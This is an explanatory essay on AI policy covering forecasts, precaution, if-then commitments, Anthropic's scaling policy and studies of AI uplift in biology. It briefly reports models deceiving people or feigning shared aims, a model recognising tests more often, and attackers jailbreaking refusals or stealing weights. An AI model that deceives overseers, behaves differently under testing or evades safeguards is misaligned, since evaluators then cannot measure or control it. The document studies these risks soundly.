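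They don't trust governments to write detailed rules in advance. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a US law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. They think SB 1047 would also have become outdated quickly. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and a few months after its veto DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have updated the definition, but California's legislature would have had to pass another law.

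But institutions also tend to notice fast growth too late. For more than a decade, the International Energy Agency predicted that the growth of solar power would level off or fall, while the industry grew by roughly 25 per cent a year. Winter and Bullock therefore want governments to prepare before the need is obvious, and they think almost any amount of money would be worth spending on preparation. Their proposals are mostly about information, people and security.

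Requiring companies to share information is the least burdensome measure. By one estimate, a federal reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months, but the government abandoned it after Trump revoked the order behind it. Whistleblowers could report what companies leave out. California's SB 53 protects employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess or manage such risks. Federal protection matters because a company could probably have released a model as capable as Mythos without warning and without breaking any law, so an employee who reported the plan would not have been reporting a crime.

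Governments also need people who can understand the reports. Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve of private-sector experts whom the US government could call on in an emergency. They note that Britain gives its AI Security Institute about ten times as much funding as the US gives its counterpart, and consider even Britain's funding far too low. To protect models from theft, they propose detailed voluntary security standards, with compliance a condition of federal grants and contracts.

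These steps would make late action more likely to succeed, which in the simple model of acting and waiting makes waiting less harmful. They would help less if officials saw the danger clearly but lacked the power to stop it. Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers off their list because governments might abuse them, citing the Department of War's use of wartime authorities against Anthropic in a contract dispute. The fear is sensible, but without those powers Congress might have to pass a law during the emergency, and by their count it enacted only 27 laws in 2023.

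Winter and Bullock argue that spending on a measure with a 95 per cent chance of being wasted is worthwhile if it has a 5 per cent chance of improving the most important transition in history. This is close to the reasoning of people who want to halt AI because of a small chance of disaster, which Winter and Bullock reject. The difference is that wasted preparation costs taxpayers money, while a needless halt could lead to deaths.

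### The precautionary argument

People who would halt or heavily restrict AI based on a forecast usually argue that it could cause irreversible harm. A legislature can repeal a bad law, though it can't undo all the damage the law did, but nobody can reverse human extinction or recall a pathogen that has spread around the world. They conclude that policymakers should risk restricting AI too much rather than too little, even when disaster is unlikely, because they can correct that mistake.

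This is a form of the precautionary principle. In its strictest version, the principle prohibits any activity that might endanger health or safety until its proponent proves it safe. Nobody could have proved that electricity or cars were safe, and nobody could prove it of advanced AI. This version also defeats itself, because restrictions can be dangerous too. Winter and Bullock argue that overregulation made nuclear power too expensive to compete, and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that more reactors would have prevented. Under the strict principle, regulators could hardly have adopted those rules either.

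Defenders of precaution can give up the strict version of the precautionary principle without losing much. The European Union's version, which the AI Act's Code of Practice invokes, compares the disadvantages of regulating with those of not regulating. Some scholars keep the strict version only for catastrophes, arguing that a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock accept this logic but doubt that it can guide AI policy. They argue that the benefits might be just as large, since AI could prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and that halting research in democracies might leave it to authoritarian states.

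A fair reply to the claim about benefits is that a delay postpones most of them, while extinction ends them for good. The exception is a disaster that AI would have prevented during the delay, and the chance of that has to be weighed against the chance that AI causes one in the same period. The point about authoritarian states is harder to answer, because a halt in one country may reduce the risk very little unless its rivals stop too.

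Delaying AI can also lead to deaths. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and he believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose AI-designed treatments will save 5 million lives a year, and a one-year pause delays them by a year, so that 5 million people die who would have been saved. If the danger is that AI kills all 8 billion people, the pause on average saves more lives than are lost to the delay if it cuts that risk by more than 5 million ÷ 8 billion, or about 0.06 percentage points. If the worst danger is a pandemic that kills 20 million, the pause has to cut the risk by more than 25 percentage points.

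Precaution is therefore far easier to justify when the risk is extinction than when it is a terrible but limited disaster, and people who speak only of "catastrophic risk" blur the two. Neither calculation justifies the pause if it doesn't lower the risk.

A further objection is that anyone can invoke a forecast, including people who would profit from the restriction. Amodei's September essay called for slower progress in AI capabilities. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that an Anthropic proposal for a global slowdown was a genuine call to slow down. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations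 of hype and of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulators.

A stake in a forecast is a good reason to check it, but not to assume it is false. Casper and colleagues found interests on the other side too, among those who asked for more evidence. Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse. He objects to letting the industry police itself, which is an argument for having people outside it write the rules. To guard against regulatory capture, Anderljung and colleagues, several of whom worked for AI companies, recommend consulting a wide range of groups, relying on independent experts and making former officials wait before they take jobs with companies they regulated.

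### Anthropic's delayed training run

Amodei has since slowed his own company on the basis of a projection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted the delay. The decision could not have rested on tests of the model, because the model did not exist yet.

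Three weeks earlier, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. In August, the most bullish of them had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. A forecast that changes this much in three months may well justify acting quickly, but it would be awkward to write into a statute.

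Some forecasters think a delay much longer than six weeks is necessary. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but thinks only many years of slowdown could make the risk very small. A six-week delay may still help more than its length suggests, because security work is most useful when developers finish it before there is a more valuable model to steal.

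Anthropic also promised not to use any new frontier model for research on more capable AI in the first 14 days after training it. Amodei wants the industry to wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effects of 14-day and 60-day waits. The 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and the 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are short because researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei hoped in September that slowing down might gain a year or two.

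Some critics think this approach is too timid. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who ought to stop, and compares Amodei's offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate a slowdown with China, because the American lead is much too short for the United States to slow down alone for many years. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first, though he says Anthropic would stop if it believed that AI could not be built safely. Amodei and these critics disagree less about whether to act on a projection than about how much time safety research needs and whether China would agree to slow down.

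Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If one company slows down alone, its rivals can use the time to catch up. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, had made a similar point about an earlier slowdown at Anthropic, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". A law could require every developer in its jurisdiction to wait, but legislators would then have to decide how confident in a forecast they must be to impose that delay on everyone.

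## The middle position: rules fixed in advance and triggered by later evidence

Lawmakers can put off part of that decision by agreeing on what should happen if a dangerous capability appears, without agreeing on when it will. In an if-then commitment, a company or government decides in advance that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer must delay releasing the model and may have to stop developing it. Holden Karnofsky explained this approach in a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He had helped develop it the year before with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and he later joined Anthropic.

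Someone who expects the capability next year can support such a commitment because it should soon produce strong safeguards. Someone who thinks the capability will never arrive can support it too, because it should require little more than some testing. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published policies of this kind by the time Karnofsky wrote. He wanted companies to find out which rules were practical, and regulators to enforce those rules later.

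### One tripwire, from threat to safeguard

Karnofsky calls the capability in the "if" half of a commitment a tripwire. His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and fewer still also want to. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would give that expertise to anyone with access to it. He therefore sets the tripwire at the ability to advise a malicious novice well enough that the novice has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He suggests defining the novice as someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, and a substantial chance as one above 10 per cent.

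The ideal test would measure the model's uplift by having novices try to make the weapon with and without it. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky describes substitutes that get easier and less informative:

- Novices attempt laboratory tasks as hard as the worst steps of making a weapon, but with a harmless organism.
- A human expert plays the part of a future model and advises novices by chat. The transcripts reveal where advice helps most, and testers can turn them into automated questions.
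- The model answers questions about chemistry and biology.

Most testers in 2024 relied on asking models questions. Answering questions is much easier than guiding someone through laboratory work, so a model that does badly is probably far from the tripwire, but a good score is only weak evidence that a model has reached it. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, therefore proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice. In one, a model would guide an amateur from start to finish through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous capability, but nobody would have a practical way to find out, so Karnofsky thinks developers should assume a strong possibility that the model has it.

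The safeguards in his example address two ways an attacker could get the advice. An attacker can "jailbreak" a model by wording requests so that it ignores its training to refuse them, or can remove that training altogether if they have the model's weights. The commitment therefore allows a developer to release the model only where determined people reliably fail to extract the advice, and to store it only where terrorists are highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't meet both conditions shouldn't even keep the model. To check the first condition, testers try to break the safeguards, and the developer may rely on the safeguards only if the testers fail.

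Publishing the weights would defeat both safeguards, which suggests a rule against releasing such a model openly. Karnofsky does not settle whether there should be such a rule, because open models also have large benefits.

### Why testing has to start below the threshold

Safeguards of this kind take a long time to build. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model becomes dangerous at 80 points on some test, that models gain 4 points a month, and that the safeguards take five months to build. The developer has to start building them at 60 points. If models begin to gain 8 points a month, a developer that starts at 60 will have a model at 80 points after two and a half months, with the safeguards only half built, so it would need to start at 40.

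Karnofsky calls this margin a buffer. Developers also need it because their tests are easier than the real task and because customers may get more out of a model than the testers did. But the size of the buffer depends on a forecast of how fast models will improve. OpenAI included a buffer in the early version of its if-then policy, the Preparedness Framework. The framework requires tighter security for models that reach "(or are forecasted to reach)" a high level of risk, according to a passage quoted in Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper.

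Forecasts also decide which tripwires go on the list. One of Karnofsky's criteria is that the capability might emerge relatively soon. Another is that the threat has a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. Applying the second criterion means guessing how society will respond. AI-assisted fraud might not qualify, for instance, because early cases would push banks to improve their defences before the losses grew too large. His six candidates were:

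- helping a novice make a chemical or biological weapon
- helping a state with moderate resources make a much worse one
- making professional persuasion far cheaper
- greatly improving such a state's hacking
- greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable software flaws
- automating research on AI itself

Mythos suggests that Karnofsky was right to list hacking. The attacks from developers' own experiments in the summer of 2026 fit his list less well. He did mention that a tripwire might call for protection against models that seek power for themselves, but he noted that the science behind such protection was young.

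Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) write in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that if-then commitments "partially escape" the need for prediction, because nobody has to say when a threshold will be crossed. The escape is only partial because someone must still predict which dangers need thresholds. The paper's example of narrow planning is Britain, where an influenza pandemic topped the government's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, and the preparations did not allow for people who spread COVID-19 without symptoms. If-then commitments can fail in the same way if the first serious danger is one that nobody listed.

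### Acting when a capability can't be ruled out

Tests often cannot show either that a model has a dangerous capability or that it safely lacks it, so a commitment has to settle who bears the burden of proof. Anthropic put the burden on itself in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. The policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. A model needed the next level of protection if it reached a capability threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" one.

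In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, the first time it had used them. The company had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need these protections, but expected that a later one might. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it began preparing the safeguards in anticipation of future models. It activated them for Opus 4 after inconclusive testing, writing that it had not determined whether the model needed them.

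The protections covered the two routes in Karnofsky's example. Separate AI classifiers checked requests and answers as they passed through the system and blocked a narrow class of material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop extended help with making a weapon, not to hide single facts that anyone can look up. To protect the weights, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave its systems, which makes it harder to copy a very large file before somebody notices. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate questions, and said it might relax the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

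OpenAI took a similar step two months later, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the product as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which it defined as being able to give a novice meaningful help in causing severe biological harm. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the product could do so and described its decision as precautionary. Anthropic had followed a rule, set in advance, for handling an unclear result, whereas OpenAI chose to act as if its product had reached the "High" level.

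This standard protects people earlier than one that requires proof, and it removes a developer's reason to test badly, since a weak test can't clear a model. But uncertainty alone is enough to trigger it. As models learn to pass every easy test, developers will be unable to rule out the capability in nearly all of the most advanced models, including some harmless ones. The trigger would then work much like a compute threshold, covering any sufficiently advanced model. That may be acceptable if the safeguards are cheap. The ASL-3 safeguards apparently were, since Anthropic (2026) reported putting them in place at a reasonable cost to the company. A year-long halt would be much harder to justify on a test result that nobody can interpret.

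### Security thresholds and pressure from rivals

The burden of safeguards depends on the company as well as on the threat. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, described this problem for security in a February 2025 talk, *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025). Many company policies borrow a scale from the research organisation RAND, on which security level 3 should keep out criminal hacking groups and the levels above it are meant to resist governments. Some companies at the forefront of AI research have fewer than 30 employees. One person told Painter that meeting the security requirements might mean moving the whole team off its research.

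Painter had also seen these commitments work inside companies. Managers tend to see the people who build new models as central to the business and the security team as a useful extra. Once a lack of security can delay the next model, he said, managers hire more security staff.

Painter was less confident about the "if", the evidence that would trigger a rule. Companies mostly justified releasing their models by showing that the models could not do dangerous things, and that was becoming difficult. METR had spent months writing AI research tasks that took human experts eight hours, and models already performed about as well as those experts did in their first two hours. Painter suggested that some tripwires might have to use other evidence, such as how much a company relies on AI for its own research, or reports of incidents. Developers would also have to show that their controls work on a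 model that has the dangerous capability.

His other concern was what a company should do when a rival ignores the rules. Early proposals, including Karnofsky's, had an escape clause that let a company stop following its commitment if a developer without one was close to building a more capable model. Under the version Painter described, the company would also have to tell the authorities that the risk had become intolerable and call for the state to intervene. He thought developers would quite likely feel pressure to cross their own red lines because somebody else was crossing them. If that happened, he wanted them to say so openly, because the public and governments might know how to solve a problem that no single company could.

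### Version 3 of Anthropic's policy

A year after Painter's talk, Anthropic replaced the central promise of its policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3, released on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

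Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. The thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. It supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish. This uncertain evidence was enough for Anthropic to protect its own models but not to persuade other companies or governments to act.

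The political climate had also turned against regulation, and the safeguards for later levels looked too demanding for one company. RAND says its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable national hacking agencies, is "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the later levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, sets out plans for Anthropic that differ from its recommendations for the industry. One threshold covers models that could replace the few specialists able to help a well-funded team develop a new chemical or biological weapon. For such models, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at RAND's level 4. For itself, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, extended to more uses. It writes that it "cannot commit"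 to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. Under separate commitments, it would follow them where it can be confident that other developers are doing the same.

Karnofsky's company would keep its promise by default and could drop it if a rival broke ranks, while Anthropic will meet the full standard only if its rivals do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while careless ones went on, the careless ones would set the pace of development. This is a serious argument, but any company in a race can make it. Anthropic's earlier promise was valuable mainly because it might have held even when keeping it hurt the company.

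Developers would also have to make a strong argument that a model is safe, instead of meeting a fixed list of safeguards. Anthropic concedes that people will disagree about what counts as a good argument, and thinks outside bodies should eventually judge. In the meantime, it publishes reports on its models' risks every three to six months. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress on them. The policy requires outside experts to review the reports in some circumstances.

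The new thresholds also rely more on forecasts. One covers AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the previous rate, plausibly because of automation. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double that rate, one year would bring two years of progress, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. To apply the doubling test, the company has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe.

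Anthropic had revised version 3 four times by July. Frequent revision lets a company correct badly chosen tripwires, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to hold the company to what it promised before the evidence arrived.

### Tripwires that nobody set

A harsher criticism is that the industry has already passed the points where a cautious person would once have told it to stop. Some AI safety advocates suggest that an if-then commitment written in 2020 would have required a pause if an AI deceived people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Researchers have since observed both. The advocates want companies to honour this imagined commitment retroactively, by pausing until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and the companies have adopted them.

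Hindsight makes this exercise too easy. Someone writing in 2020 might have chosen a tripwire that proved harmless to cross, just as early fears about GPT-2 proved unfounded. ASL-3 also shows that a tripwire a company wrote down can have an effect. But the complaint identifies a real weakness, because people get used to each new ability as it arrives and tend to base the next threshold on what models can already do. A commitment protects against this only if somebody other than the developer can object when the threshold moves.

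### Whether if-then rules have led to any law

In 2024 the newsletter Transformer described three ways to enforce if-then commitments. Companies could adopt them voluntarily, governments could require companies to write and obey their own, or governments could write them. Transformer favored the second approach, which SB 1047 took, arguing that companies under competitive pressure would break voluntary promises and that officials did not yet know enough to write the details.

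Anthropic says company policies like its own helped shape California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, all of which require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. GovAI agrees that these policies served as a foundation for such laws.

Some safety advocates object that they were promised rules triggered by dangerous capabilities, whereas these laws apply to large developers from the start. They also say that nobody has worked out how to connect capability tests to government action, and that the effort spent on tests and company policies should have gone into direct measures such as liability or limits on data centres. Defenders answer that proposals to slow AI deliberately have made even less progress. They also think that a pause in 2023 would have meant losing useful safety research while preventing almost no risk.

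Lawmakers adopted the practice of writing if-then plans but let companies choose the triggers and the responses. Executive Order 14409 comes closer to connecting a test to government, but the steps it sets out for developers after the test are voluntary.

A government tripwire would also require officials who are ready to act when a model crosses it. Mengesha and colleagues point out that developers' thresholds differ widely and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. They want states to check and enforce developers' commitments, and to decide beforehand who will act and with what powers. In a small pilot, they rated 13 government capabilities against hypothetical crises and judged up to 12 of them indispensable in some scenarios where people lost control of an AI system. The ratings came from their own team, so the number is only illustrative.

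### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The Trump administration chose voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Trump also called it an accord on "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

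1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including hacking, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the process and receives the reports.

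None of these layers sets a capability at which a company has to add safeguards or stop. A company that honoured the whole agreement could still decide for itself what to do if it found that its model can help a novice build a weapon. The agreement also has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a start, and the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed it as a step towards a standard for self-regulation.

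In his Carnegie Endowment paper two years earlier, Karnofsky expected formal standards and outside audits to gain ground within one or two years, and thought governments might be able to write tested if-then rules into regulation after about two. The Joint Commitment came at roughly the time he expected audits to gain ground. He also warned against expecting voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

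## How reliably a dangerous capability can be demonstrated

Whether a company's promise or a law sets the threshold for a dangerous capability, somebody has to decide what evidence shows that a model has crossed it. In biology, the evidence may be that a model answers questions about laboratory work better than experts do, that it completes practical computer tasks such as planning how to assemble a piece of DNA, that it helps an untrained person succeed at a laboratory bench, or that someone has used it to make a weapon. Evidence later in this list is more convincing but takes longer to collect, and the last kind comes only with the harm itself.

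A regulator could set the trigger at any of these links. The choice matters because in 2025 the leading models beat expert virologists on an exam but gave novices no clear advantage in a laboratory.

### An exam for virologists

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, built the Virology Capabilities Test to measure how well a model can help when an experiment goes wrong. Its paper *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 experts wrote more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Each question describes an experiment, often with a picture, and the answer is what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed the questions, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer with a web search, which left 322. It also left out material it considered too hazardous.

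OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, against an average of 22.1 per cent for expert virologists. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because o3 took the whole test while each virologist answered only questions from their own specialities. When o3 was compared with each virologist on just the questions that virologist had answered, it did better than 94 per cent of them. A competent virologist can still score low, because the answer key contains what a few specialists agreed on, and a single expert often disagrees with the consensus. SecureBio thinks models do well because they have absorbed the views of many specialists.

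SecureBio published the results of its exam in April 2025, and they showed that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could already outperform the median expert when it was released in February 2024. A regulator waiting for this demonstration would have learned of the capability 14 months after the public got access to it, because nobody had written the test.

Scores on the exam have kept rising. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0 per cent, above every expert who had taken the exam. Epoch AI lists the exam among the three public biology benchmarks that AI companies use most. With scores this high, the exam can no longer help a company show that its model is safe.

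### Novices in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory biology. The study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked on their devices.

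Both groups worked in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI, but no protocols and nobody to ask for help. They had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports a study in which people attempted three core tasks that stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Four people with AI models finished all three, as did five people without them. The paper also gives the success rates for each task.

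| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The difference in the last row was not statistically significant, so it could easily be due to chance. Two more successes in the AI group would have put that group ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for far more successes, about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. With so few successes, a trial of this size had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore good evidence against a huge effect, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

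Other results suggest that AI may have had a moderate effect. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. In an additional, unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

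### Why the exam and the trial disagree

Experts wrote the exam questions in technical language and supplied the relevant facts and pictures. A novice has to work out what to ask, notice wrong answers, and carry out the instructions by hand. Two-thirds of the exam questions include an image, but 40 per cent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a technique is easier to copy from a video than from text.

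But poor bench skills were only part of the problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. To assemble the DNA, participants first had to choose the right pieces from a list, which they could do entirely on a computer. Only 29 people in the AI group had the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 finished the task, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41 per cent. The original analysis implied a rate of 21 per cent because it counted 56 people as having chosen correctly, although many of them had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones.

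The models had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written prompts. The 41 per cent figure probably overstates the benefit of a workable plan, because the people who arrived at the bench with one may also have been more able. Still, the finding means the trial's reassuring result will hold for less time, since a better model can correct bad advice.

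It might not make up for a lack of tacit knowledge, the skill biologists gain through practice at the bench. How much this lack protects against misuse is disputed. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so governments should not count on inexperience to stop an attacker. The trial gives their view some support, because more than half of the internet-only group taught themselves to grow human cells, though far fewer managed the other core tasks.

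### What each result would trigger

A law covering any model that beat the median virologist on the exam would have applied to Gemini 1.5 Pro, o3 and many others, while a law that required a significant gain in novices' laboratory success would have covered none of the models in the trial. Under a standard like the one Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4, which requires safeguards until a developer can rule the capability out, coverage would depend on how large a gain counts as dangerous, because Active Site's results make a fivefold gain at a typical task very unlikely but are compatible with a twofold one.

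Company policies rarely put a number on how much help for novices counts as "meaningful". OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, which treated the product as "High" capability in biology, appeared on 17 July 2025, while Active Site's trial was still running. The trial ended a month later, but it could not show whether OpenAI had been too cautious, partly because nobody had set that threshold.

Karnofsky's tripwire sets a threshold of 10 per cent, and neither group in the trial reached it on the full set of core tasks. Participants had only 156 hours, roughly four weeks of full-time work, while the novice in his tripwire has six months. But Active Site gave them an equipped laboratory and did not require them to combine the tasks into one project, as an attacker would have to.

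AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary published with the exam results, declared that the link between AI and biological risk was now proven. It said that giving hundreds of millions of people a virologist's skills would raise the risk by orders of magnitude. The trial undercuts that estimate, at least for novices using 2025 models, because users did not gain the models' skills that easily.

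The commentary's practical advice holds up better. It recommended that developers block detailed instructions on dangerous pathogens by default, except for researchers they had vetted, and warned that such safeguards take months to build. Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, reached the same view from the opposite result. Writing for METR (2026), he urged companies to have tested safeguards ready before any trial shows they are needed.

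### How a test can miss a capability

Prompting a model well enough to bring out its full ability is difficult. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested how well seven AI models could choose and run specialised biology software. Many scored around 80 per cent on general questions about which tool to use, but all did worse when the question was part of a realistic research problem. Giving the models more biological detail sometimes improved the results and sometimes made them worse, and the researchers concluded that even a biology expert might struggle to predict which information would help. Testers who try a few sensible prompts therefore can't be sure they have seen the best the model can do.

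Refusals can hide a capability too. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 per cent of SecureBio's questions about especially worrying pathogens. If testers mark refusals as wrong answers, the score may understate the model's capability, and an attacker who found a way around the refusals would get access to it. GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task and then gave a partly correct answer.

Righetti notes that outside developers may need months to build the tools that make a new model most useful, so tests before release cannot include those tools. Hong and colleagues point to specialised biology systems that appeared after their trial and make fewer of the kinds of errors that held back their participants. Robots may also replace some of the handwork, and a trial of novices working by hand would not detect a danger that arose that way. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biology tasks that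 require software, describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA successfully.

A trial may also study the wrong people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Righetti expects trials with experts to be much harder to run, because teams of experts are difficult to recruit and new research has no ready measure of success.

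A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), citing OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor.

### How a test can raise a false alarm

Tests can also overstate a capability when skill in the test doesn't carry over to the task that matters. The clearest example is the gap between computer work and laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a 2026 study in which novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. That figure would have been far too high as a forecast of laboratory success with the models of 2025.

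Small studies make false alarms and misses more likely. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists earlier laboratory trials with only eight and ten participants. Developers still run small studies. In one, the AI company Reflection had novices write plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus, some using its Beam model and others using a competing model, Kimi K3. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the result was not statistically significant and that nobody checked the plans in a laboratory. Even a reliable finding of no difference between the two models would not show that Beam is safe, because both could be dangerous.

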